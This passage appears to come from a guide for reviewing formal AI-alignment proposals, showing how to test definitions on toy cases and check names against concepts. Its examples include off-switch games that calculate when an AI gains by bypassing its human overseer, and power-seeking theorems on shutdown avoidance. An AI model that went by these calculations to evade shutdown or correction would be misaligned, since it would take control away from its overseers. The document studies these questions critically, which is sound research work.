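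The sample proposal's applicant could promise a Theorem 2 that allows for mistakes by the people correcting the AI. Suppose each correction still shrinks the misalignment to at most c times its previous value, but can also add up to e of new misalignment, so that M(t+1) ≤ c·M(t) + e. Let f = e/(1 − c). Then each correction shrinks any excess of M(t) over f to at most c times its size, so by Theorem 1 the excess tends to 0. Theorem 2 would then be that the misalignment eventually falls to about f or lower.

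If c = 0.8 and e = 0.01, then f is 0.05, and no number of corrections can guarantee the goal of 0.01. To be sure of reaching it, the applicant would have to get e below 0.002, so it would make sense to spend the first months making the corrections better rather than making more of them.

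## Can the formalism be worked out on a toy case?

The promised Theorem 2 was useful because we could put numbers into it. Some applicants never do this with their own formalism, but a reviewer can do it for them with a toy case, meaning a small, fully specified example.

### How to run the test

1. Choose the smallest case that isn't trivial. An AI with only one possible action will satisfy almost any definition of safety, so allow at least one real choice and one way for things to go wrong.
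2. Replace every symbol with a number, a list or a rule. Keep a note of any value you had to invent because the applicant didn't supply it.
3. Calculate the result that the applicant claims.
4. Build a second case where the claim should fail, usually by breaking one of its conditions, and calculate again.

The second case matters because applicants naturally pick examples that work. It also shows how much the claim depends on the condition the reviewer broke.

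If a symbol has no possible value, the applicant has named a quantity without defining it, and nobody can judge a theorem about it yet. The sample proposal's d(H, A_t) is an example.

Sometimes every symbol in the toy case has a value, but only trivial objects satisfy the definitions. The theorems may then be correct, but they don't apply to the systems the applicant cares about, so the applicant needs a weaker definition.

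The claim may also turn out false in a case that meets all its stated conditions. This is often the most useful result, because the counterexample tends to show which condition is missing.

### Ten questions for the sample proposal

Let d again be the share of questions on which the AI disagrees with the human panel, this time with only ten two-option questions so that we can track every answer. Suppose the AI starts with three wrong answers, counting the panel's answers as right, so M(0) = 0.3. If each correction fixes one error and changes nothing else, M goes from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each value is at most two-thirds of the one before, so Theorem 1's condition holds with c = 2/3.

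In the second case, a correction can have side effects. Three of the ten questions are requests for medical advice, so similar that the AI always treats them alike. It answers all three, but the panel would refuse one of them. The AI's other two errors are on unrelated questions. When people correct the medical error, the AI starts refusing all three requests. It is now wrong about two of them instead of one, so M rises from 0.3 to 0.4. No c below 1 makes 0.4 ≤ c × 0.3 true, so Theorem 1's condition fails. The AI isn't "corrigible" by the applicant's definition either.

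More corrections can't bring M to 0 as long as the AI treats the three medical requests alike, because the panel treats them differently. Once people have fixed the two unrelated errors, M is 0.2. Correcting either of the remaining errors makes the AI answer all three medical requests again, which lowers M to 0.1. Correcting the one remaining error raises M back to 0.2, and it alternates between these two values until the year ends.

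Theorem 1 is still correct. But the AI violated its condition just by applying a correction to similar cases, which is how people usually want an AI to learn from corrections. The applicant could study this by measuring how often fixing one answer spoils others.

### A definition that only constant functions satisfy

Suppose another applicant wants an AI whose behaviour changes smoothly as its instructions change. Let x be how cautious the instructions tell the AI to be, from 0 to 1, and let f(x) be the share of requests it refuses. The applicant calls the AI "stable" if there is a constant C such that, for all x and y,

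|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^α.

This is called a Hölder condition, and mathematicians normally use it with α between 0 and 1. With α = 1, it limits how steeply f can rise or fall. The applicant wants f to be even smoother and so chooses α = 2.

An obvious function to try is f(x) = x. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1, f changes by 0.1 and the limit is C × 0.01, so C must be at least 10. Between 0 and 0.01, C must be at least 100. As the points get closer together, C has to grow without limit, so no constant works. Any other function that isn't constant will fail too, for every α above 1:

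1. Take any two points a and b, with a below b, and cut the interval between them into n equal parts. Each part has length (b − a)/n.
2. Across one part, f changes by at most C((b − a)/n)^α.
3. Across all n parts, f changes by at most n times as much, which simplifies to C(b − a)^α / n^(α−1).
4. Because α is above 1, this limit shrinks toward 0 as n grows. The difference between f(a) and f(b) doesn't depend on how finely we cut the interval, so it must be 0.

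With C = 1 and α = 2, for example, f can change by at most 0.1 between 0 and 1 if we use 10 parts, and by at most 0.001 if we use 1,000.

A "stable" AI therefore refuses the same share of requests whatever its instructions say about caution. The applicant could prove many theorems about stable AIs, and a proof assistant would accept them all. The exclusion test wouldn't reveal the problem, because this definition rules out almost everything, but trying one ordinary function would. A constant function would have passed, so a reviewer might ask for natural examples rather than just any example.

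### The off-switch game

The test can also show that a piece of formalism works. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper suggests building a robot that tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

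In their game, the robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch. They proved that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

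For a toy case, let U be +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The human knows the value of U, but the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.
- Deferring to a perfect human is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot gains 0.4 by leaving the switch alone, as the formula in the theorem predicts.

The claim can fail if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e, or 1.2 − 1.6e. Once e passes 0.25, this falls below the 0.8 the robot gets by bypassing the human. At e = 0.5, when the human chooses at random, deferring is worth only 0.4.

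Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this, and point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and a higher β means a less rational human. If β = 1 in our example, the human blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 27% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 0.95, which is still better than acting. If β = 2, the error rates are 27% and 38%, and deferring is worth about 0.73, so the robot should act.

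*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) lets the chance of a mistake depend on U in any way. In our example, let p be the chance that the human blocks the good action and q the chance that they allow the bad one. Deferring is better than acting when 3p + q is below 1. So a chance of blocking the good action counts three times as much against deferring as the same chance of allowing the bad one, which was hard to see when one number covered both mistakes.

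The claim can fail even when the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if the human and the AI see different things, the AI may still have a reason to disable the switch. For example, suppose the human can see whether an alarm is on, and the AI can see whether today is a test day, when alarms mean nothing. The alarm is on half the time, half of all days are test days, and the two are independent. The AI's action is worth −10 if there is a real alarm and +2 otherwise, and the AI can't tell the human whether today is a test day.

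If the AI always defers, a rational human stops the action whenever the alarm is on, because its average value is then −4. The AI therefore acts only when the alarm is off, which is worth 1 on average. Acting at once on test days and deferring on other days raises the average to 1.5, so an AI with exactly the human's preferences should bypass the human half the time.

The original theorem still holds because it assumes a rational human who knows what the action is worth. The toy cases show how much the result depends on those assumptions. A proposal that relied on the theorem would need to explain why real overseers come close enough to meeting them.

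### The free energy principle on four variables

The free energy principle may be partly a framework, but it also contains a mathematical argument about physical systems, which critics have worked through on small examples.

In a 2013 paper, the neuroscientist Karl Friston divided the variables of a system into four groups: external, sensory, active and internal. For a bacterium, the internal variables describe the inside of the cell and the external ones describe its surroundings. The two influence each other only through the sensory and active variables. Friston argued that the internal variables would then appear to encode beliefs about the external ones, and that these beliefs would be the ones Bayes' rule recommends. (Bayes' rule is the standard way to update probabilities on evidence.)

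Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, tried this on systems with one variable in each group. Each variable drifts back toward zero while random noise disturbs it, and some of the other variables push it up or down in proportion to their own values.

They first checked an assumption about the Markov blanket. The sensory and active variables form a Markov blanket if, once we know their values, knowing the internal variable gives us no further information about the external one. This condition can fail even when the internal and external variables have no direct influence on each other. In one of their systems, where every permitted influence has a strength of −2/3, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 after we fix the other two. The correlation remains because both have responded to earlier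 sensory and active values, which we can't fully infer from the current ones.

Another system shows that the central lemma is false as Friston stated it, even when there is a Markov blanket. In this system, the external variable responds to the active one, and nothing else interacts. The best estimate of the external variable is then a quarter of the active one. The lemma requires a belief that depends only on the internal variable and whose distance from the correct belief doesn't change with the active variable. But the internal variable here is unrelated noise, so a belief that depends only on it can't change with the best estimate, and its distance from the correct belief must change as the active variable does.

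In the last system, the lemma's equations hold but the interpretation fails. The variables form a chain (external, sensory, active, internal), and each influences its neighbours with strength 1/2. If the sensory variable has the value s, the correct belief about the external variable is a bell curve centred on s/2. Biehl and colleagues showed that the equations also hold for a bell curve of the same width centred on any fixed number μ. Its distance from the correct belief, measured by KL divergence, is ½(μ − s/2)². If s = 2, the correct centre is 1, but choosing μ = 11 gives a distance of 50, and μ = 101 gives 5,000. So the equations don't show that the system has inferred anything about its surroundings.

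Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied quickly in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, writing that some of the observations were correct but "none confound the FEP". They agreed that the absence of direct influence doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. They said the principle applies only to systems that have both properties, and conceded that early versions had not made this explicit. They also said that beliefs belong to the average internal state for given sensory and active values, not to the internal state at any one moment.

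Friston and colleagues replied that the size of the error doesn't matter as long as it stays about the same as the system moves, because a constant error doesn't change the direction of movement. They admitted that nothing guarantees this. Alternatively, they said, we can stipulate that the belief is the correct one, but then we can't say what form it takes.

I find the reply about missing conditions reasonable and the one about errors much weaker. If a belief can be wrong by any constant amount, the equations still describe how the system moves, but we have little reason to call that movement inference. No behaviour could show that the belief was wrong if it is correct by stipulation. Biehl and colleagues accept that their technical objections don't apply to the version with average states, but they call it a different proposal. They also note that the sensory and active variables fully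 determine the average internal state, so it is unclear in what sense the internal variables hold the beliefs.

### Average behaviour in linear systems

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested the newer versions of the principle. They observed that after about 15 years of papers, there were few concrete examples of working through every step of the argument for a well-studied system. They chose linear systems whose variables influence one another only weakly, because these have exact solutions and are the simplest systems that can behave in the required way.

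The argument requires a Markov blanket and the absence of certain circulating flows between the groups of variables. A circulating flow carries a system around, like water in a whirlpool, without making it more likely to be in one place than another. In these systems, both requirements held only for a narrow range of settings, in which the groups essentially had to influence each other equally in both directions. Living things rarely have such a balanced relationship with their environment.

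Aguilera and colleagues also examined the claim that a system behaves like a Bayesian reasoner on average. This claim is about the average rate of change of one variable for a given value of another, which can be a very poor guide to what the system does. They show this with a two-variable system. For a simple numerical example, suppose y changes at the rate −y + 2b and b changes at the rate −b − y, with equal random noise in both. Without the noise, the system would spiral in toward zero.

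If we know only b, the best estimate of y is b/5. The average rate of change of y is then −b/5 + 2b, or 1.8b, which has the same sign as the estimate and is nine times as large. So the average flow seems to push y away from zero, although the system is always being pulled back toward it. A similar mismatch appeared in simulations with six variables, where a quantity that followed the average flow wandered off at random but the true one did not.

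### Do toy cases mislead?

In their reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) called the analysis rigorous and said it had improved their understanding of the principle, though they thought its reading of part of the theory was wrong. In another reply, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) judged the derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that the usual version did not suit certain simple systems, and conjectured that a version about whole paths through time would do better.

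Other defenders argued against looking for Markov blankets in small systems. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), Markov blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, and most physical systems are large. Theorists could object to many toy cases for the same reason. For example, a theory of superintelligence isn't meant to describe an AI that answers ten questions.

Whether a toy case is a fair test depends on what the theory claims. If the claim covers every system of a certain kind, one small counterexample refutes it, so the four-variable systems were fair tests of the 2013 lemma. If the claim covers only large systems, a small counterexample doesn't refute it, but the applicant should be able to show the claim becoming more accurate as the examples grow. The law of large numbers passes this check, since the chance that a fair coin gives between 40% and 60% heads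 rises from 66% for 10 tosses to 96% for 100 and almost exactly 100% for 1,000.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, offer an argument of this kind for the free energy principle. They accept that limiting which variables influence each other doesn't guarantee a blanket, and derive the extra condition that does. Roughly, an external variable and an internal one must not link to the same sensory variable. If every variable has only a few links, this overlap becomes less likely as the system grows. For example, suppose each external and internal variable links to three sensory variables chosen at random. The chance that a given external variable and a given internal one share none is 29% with 10 sensory variables, 91% with 100, and 99% with 1,000.

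But a blanket requires that no pair share a link. With 1,000 external and 1,000 internal variables there are a million pairs, and about 9,000 of them would still share one. So size doesn't produce an exact blanket if the links are random. It might if the links are local, so that the sensory variables next to the outside are never the ones next to the inside. The blanket would then come from the layout, which we can test on a small system. The four-variable chain has this layout and an exact blanket. Heins and Da Costa leave open whether real systems are local enough.

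Aguilera and colleagues, by contrast, think that an argument that fails in simple linear systems is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where the variables are more entangled. This is plausible, since stronger influences add terms to their equations that would all have to cancel, but they have not proved it and say it needs more work. So the toy cases settled the question for the 2013 lemma but not for large systems, where both sides are relying on their expectations.

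Theories of ideal agents are easier to test, because an ideal agent can face a very small problem. The off-switch game assumes an idealised, perfectly rational human, and two possible values of U were enough to check the theorem. Leike and Hutter needed only simple environments for their result about AIXI and Pareto optimality. An applicant who says that a theory of ideal agents can't be tried on any small problem should explain what goes wrong when someone tries.

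Toy cases are more likely to mislead when they succeed. A success shows that the definitions are consistent and that the claim is true in at least one case, but the claim may fail in the next. In the off-switch game, for example, the argument for deferring fails when the information is different. The arithmetic can also be correct while few people would accept the answer. Critics have made this complaint about integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness.

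## Does the formal object match the concept it is named after?

Critics of integrated information theory doubt that the quantity it measures is consciousness. A proposal can pass all four earlier tests and still have this problem, because none of them checks whether a formal object matches the concept it is named after. The reviewer starts the matching test by removing the object's name.

### How to run the test

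The first step, giving the formal object a meaningless name, comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he criticised AI programmers for naming parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Such "wishful mnemonics" take for granted what the program was supposed to demonstrate. His remedy, quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), was to call the program's main loop G0034 and see whether you could still convince anyone that G0034 did some part of understanding.

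A reviewer can treat a proposal the same way:

1. Replace each suggestive name with a neutral label, in the prose as well as the formulas.
2. Reread the conclusions and mark any that no longer follow.
3. For each marked conclusion, write out the bridging claim it needs, meaning the informal claim that the formal object stands for a given real thing or everyday concept.
4. Look for a case that meets the definition but isn't an example of the concept. Then look for an example of the concept that fails the definition.

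How much a mismatch matters depends on how the definition is used. If a definition of safety includes dangerous systems, somebody may deploy one. If it excludes some safe systems, the applicant may only have to work harder than necessary, and a definition meant as a sufficient condition will always exclude some. Many borrowed names are harmless because nobody draws conclusions from their ordinary meanings, as with "rings" and "fields" in mathematics.

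Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, applied McDermott's complaint to alignment writing in *Dreams of AI alignment*, and Mitchell found the same habit in the names of AI benchmarks. Tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation covered narrow versions of reading and often allowed shortcuts, but when systems outscored people on them, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers now read better than we do. Models have improved a great deal since 2021, but a test's name is still no evidence of what it measures.

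A bad name is also hard to replace. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. The easiest time to object is therefore at the proposal stage.

### Two counterexamples to "corrigible"

Theorem 1 in the sample proposal still holds if we rename misalignment "G1" and call an AI "G2" when its G1 never rises, because the theorem needs only a sequence of non-negative numbers. But the definition of G2 doesn't imply that a G2 system lets people correct it or shut it down. That would require a bridging claim missing from the proposal, that an AI accepts correction if its distance from human values never increases. Few people would believe this claim once they saw it written out.

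Let M again be the share of 100 questions on which the AI disagrees with the human panel. Suppose an AI ignores every correction and disagrees on 20 questions every week. M never rises, so the AI counts as corrigible. It would still count as corrigible if it had locked its operators out, as long as its answers stayed the same.

Suppose a second AI does whatever its correctors tell it. One of them misreads a question and marks a right answer as wrong. The AI changes the answer, which raises M from 0.20 to 0.21. Under the definition, this AI is no longer corrigible, even though it can be corrected and the first AI, which met the definition, can't.

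Requiring Theorem 1's condition instead would reject the AI that ignores corrections, but it would still wrongly reject the obedient one. A better measure would be the share of corrections after which the AI gives the answer people told it to give. That share is 0% for the AI that ignores corrections and 100% for the obedient one, which follows even mistaken corrections.

Even this covers only part of the concept, since an AI could adopt every corrected answer and still resist being switched off. An accurate name would be "uptake of corrections". To claim more, the applicant would have to include shutdown in the formalism, as the off-switch game does by letting the robot bypass the switch.

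### Carnap's standard for a good match

No exact definition agrees with an everyday concept in every case, so a reviewer needs some idea of how much mismatch to accept. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap wanted the new concept to have four qualities, all of them matters of degree:

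- Similarity: it can stand in for the old concept in the uses the author has in mind.
- Exactness: it belongs to a reasonably clear and precise language.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people state general laws, or connects the subject to theories that already work.
- Simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three qualities require.

The author should first say which use of the word they mean. Alfred Tarski's definition of truth, for example, covers "true sentence" but not "true friend".

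Carnap's work on confirmation shows how two uses of the same word can conflict. Scientists may say that evidence confirms a theory when it makes the theory probable, or when it makes it more probable than before. If evidence raises a theory's probability from 10% to 30%, it confirms the theory in the second sense, but the theory is still probably false. If evidence lowers the probability from 95% to 90%, the theory remains well confirmed in the first sense, even though the evidence counts against it.

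Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap explained that "confirmation" has two senses, and that some of the assumptions fit one sense and some fit the other. Giving each sense its own label removes the paradox, so a reviewer who replaces names with labels should check whether any name needs two.

By these standards, the sample proposal's "corrigible" is simple, and it is exact once the applicant has chosen a distance. But it bears little similarity to the concept it is named after, and the applicant hasn't shown that it is fruitful.

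### "Location" in a model of foreign investment

Romer criticized a 2010 paper in which Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced "location" as a new input to production. Economists had already given the word precise meanings in theories of product differentiation and economic geography. The paper's equations matched neither meaning, and Romer suspected that McGrattan and Prescott had chosen the word for its associations.

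McGrattan and Prescott also assert that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. Romer asks what would raise output if the number of children and retired people grew while the workforce stayed the same, and whether a 70-year-old adds as much location as a 5-year-old.

The neutral label makes this easier to see. A reader told that "Output depends on G4, and G4 is proportional to population" will ask why G4 should be proportional to population. The original word makes the assumption sound natural, because a bigger country has more places in it.

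The name has some justification. The model is about know-how, such as brands and research, that a company can use in many places at once. A restaurant chain can usually open more branches in a country with more people, so population could be a fair stand-in for the number of places worth operating in. Economists could check this by comparing countries with similar populations but different incomes or age structures. Romer's objection is still reasonable, because the paper gave no reason to expect population to track the number of such places.

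### Fairness as a statistic

Lipton and Steinhardt report a complaint about research on fair algorithms, where "fairness", "opportunity" and "discrimination" often refer to simple statistics of a model's predictions. Some terms in this research, such as "disparate impact", come from complex legal doctrines. Lipton and Steinhardt think that researchers stop noticing the difference between the statistics and the concepts they are named after, and that policymakers get the impression that ethical requirements are easy to build into algorithms.

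One common definition of fairness is demographic parity, which requires a model to accept the same share of each group. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay. A bank picks the 50 from A who would repay, then picks 50 people from B at random, of whom about 25 would repay. It satisfies parity because it has accepted half of each group. But it has turned away about 25 people from B who would have repaid and none from A, which hardly anyone would call fair.

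The opposite case is more controversial. If 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay, and the bank lends to exactly those people, the bank violates parity. Some would call that fair because the bank judged each applicant correctly. Others would object that B's lower repayment figure may result from past injustice. So the everyday concept of fairness has no settled answer here for the definition to match.

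One defence of the statistics is that they make such disagreements explicit. Another definition, equal opportunity, requires the bank to accept the same share of good borrowers in each group. In the second example, the bank can satisfy both definitions only by lending to some people who won't repay, or by lending to nobody. People who argue about "fairness" in general terms may never notice that they are asking for both.

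A statistic can also be useful evidence without being the whole concept. US employment regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that fails this check can still defend its practice, and passing doesn't rule out discrimination. A proposal to "measure the gap in acceptance rates" is therefore easier to justify than one to "guarantee fairness", even if both use the same formula.

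### Integrated information and consciousness

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. To find it, we look for the way of cutting the system in two that disrupts these constraints least. Φ is high if even this cut disrupts them a lot.

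In May 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple systems would have an enormous Φ. One example is a square grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. A grid of n gates has about √n gates along each side, so cutting it in half breaks about √n connections, and Φ grows at roughly that rate. A grid with 100 times as many gates has about 10 times the Φ. Gates in a single line can be separated by breaking one connection, so adding more gates doesn't increase Φ. A large enough grid would therefore have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing we would regard as intelligent.

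Tononi accepted this and replied that a large enough grid would be conscious. He said our intuitions about grids are no guide, because we have no experience of being one. He argued that we should test the theory on human brains, where we know most about consciousness, and then trust it in unfamiliar cases. He cited the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness, as the theory predicts. Parts of the cortex that deal with space are also laid out rather like grids.

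Aaronson answered that the clear cases give "consciousness" its meaning, so a theory that gets them badly wrong must be about something else. With the neutral label G5, both sides agree that a big grid has more G5 than a brain. Their remaining disagreement is about the bridging claim that G5 is consciousness.

A theory with enough successes elsewhere could reasonably overrule an intuition about grids. But the evidence from brains doesn't obviously favour Φ over rival theories, which can also offer explanations for the cerebellum. Tononi would need successes that depend on Φ in particular, and predictions about humans can't directly test what the theory implies about grids.

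### "Power" in the power-seeking theorems

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Others reply that this fear comes from treating machines like people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a formal definition of power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) per step. For a state s, they define

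POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s and V*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The average runs over many possible reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front stops POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay where it is, so its POWER is the average of one such number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states chooses the better one, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two such numbers, 2/3. With three states to choose from, POWER is 3/4. This fits the everyday idea that a person with more options has more power.

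#### What the theorems prove

The theorems are about what is best for "most" reward functions. Shuffling a reward function means assigning the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions here if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions count for the claim as against it.

For example, suppose an agent can end up switched off or settle permanently in one of three rooms. The long-run rewards for these four outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, which gives 24 possible arrangements. Being switched off is best in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward stays on. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind and concluded that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. Because the rewards are assigned to states rather than whole histories, the result is stronger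 than the trivial claim that any behaviour maximises some reward.

The proofs would be just as valid if we called POWER "G6". But "AI systems will take power from people" doesn't follow from any statement about G6, and several cases pull the two apart:

- If the only rewarded state is the one where the agent is switched off, that state has the highest POWER.
- Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so the definition treats a person as having the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues raise this example themselves, and offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.
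- A person who learns Spanish has more options and hence more POWER, but has taken nothing from anyone.

Seeking POWER isn't always optimal. In one small environment from the paper, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first move has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

#### Thorstad's critique

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticised the power-seeking theorems, and he developed the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for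 it, because he has other values.

Thorstad argues that the theorems about POWER don't show that an AI would be dangerous. An agent that seeks POWER tries to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whether those are to dominate humanity or to save the whales. The result about shutdown is important mainly as a reply to someone who says we could always switch off a dangerous AI.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a set of connected states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three rooms, Dreamland contains the best of the twelve outcomes in three-quarters of all shuffles. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to go there.

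If a defender accepts this, the danger looks easy to fix, since we could offer every AI a Dreamland. If the defender instead replies that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, we can no longer infer much from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown gets weaker too.

The last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling Thorstad's values would favour a crime, but Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one. The theorems don't model how agents come to have their values, which is what matters.

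Turner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that they didn't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. They also noted that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, whereas designers usually try to specify good rewards, but replied that rewards without bad incentives may still be hard to find.

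Thorstad argues instead that AI systems trained on human text understand our values too well to go badly wrong, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how an AI agent would behave when choosing between real options.

The theorems show that fear of power-seeking need not rest on anthropomorphism, because an optimal agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any human-like instinct. This conclusion holds even if the formal object is renamed. A proposal that cites the theorems for more than this needs a claim linking them to the goals that real systems acquire.

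#### From optimal policies to trained agents

In a footnote to a later version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues note that they assume reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The assumption is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of every system. Turner has since come to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment.

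*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It shows that similar tendencies arise whenever a decision-maker is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it toward different outcomes. If more outcomes require staying on than being off, more settings will lead the agent to stay on. This covers a much wider range of agents, including some that learn from experience. But the result is still about how many settings lead to a behavior, and developers don't choose settings at random.

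Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár addressed training more directly in 2023. They considered only the goals that would have earned an agent the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that an agent with a goal from this set is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Excluding goals that training would have ruled out answers part of Thorstad's last objection. Experiments are still needed to find out which of the remaining goals training tends to produce.

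### Why a proof assistant can't settle the match

Lean checks only whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, so it would accept the proof of Theorem 1 whether we called the property "corrigible" or "G2". It can't check the bridging claim, because that claim is about real AI systems, and no real AI systems appear in the code. Lean can't even check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant by an English sentence, where both the statement and the intended meaning are mathematical.

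A well-known case from November 2025 concerns problem 124 in an online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough integer is a sum of distinct powers of the numbers in the set. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof that the answer is yes.

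It turned out that Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he posed the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier version, in which each number's zeroth power, 1, is also available. That version has a short proof:

1. List all the powers in order of size, starting with the 1s, and let x be the next power on the list.
2. For each chosen number d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
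3. Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the powers smaller than x add up to at least x − 1.
4. The new power is therefore never more than 1 above the total so far, and this is enough to reach every integer without a gap.

If we leave out the 1s, the powers of 3, 4 and 7 begin 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and we can't make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. Showing that the gaps eventually stop is then much harder. The Lean proof was correct and matched the published wording, but it didn't answer the question Erdős and his co-authors originally asked.

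Such mismatches are common. In early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described running an AI system on 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open. Of 200 candidate solutions that experts graded, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős intended. These solutions were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so mismatches don't arise only in formal languages.

Measured error rates for formal statements are also high. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked a widely used set of competition problems and found that the English and Lean versions of more than half differed. When AI systems had to both translate and prove each problem, with credit only for proofs that matched the English, correcting the statements raised the best score from 40% to 70%. In *ReForm* (2025), another group found errors of meaning in 38.5% of one set of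 formal statements written by human experts.

All these figures come from problems where a mathematician can usually say what the right statement would have been. "Human values" and "corrigible" have no agreed meaning to check a formalization against, so the error rate in alignment is probably no lower and certainly harder to measure.

Software can still help with the fourth step of the test. Before proving anything, the applicant could list cases that the definition must accept or reject, and have Lean check each one. The list for the sample proposal would include "An AI that ignores every correction is not corrigible", and the attempt to prove it would fail. Somebody has to think of the cases, but finding a counterexample to a definition is generally easier than finding a good definition.

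### When a formal concept may correct the everyday one

An applicant who is shown a counterexample can reply that the everyday concept is wrong. People used to count whales as fish. Zoologists found it more useful to exclude them, and nobody now faults their definition for not matching the old usage. Carnap used this example to show that an explication may depart from ordinary usage even in clear cases.

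Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way doesn't solve a philosophical problem but only changes the subject. Carnap answered that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is vague, so they disappear when we state them precisely. His reply works well for Hempel's paradox about confirmation. It is less convincing when people need an answer to the original question. Whether we can switch an AI off is not a confused question, and a precise answer to a different one won't help us.

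An applicant would probably have to justify a formal measure the way we justify trusting a thermometer over touch. On a cold day, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. We trust the thermometer because it agrees with touch in most ordinary cases and also predicts things that touch can't, such as when water will freeze. We also know that touch misleads us here because metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

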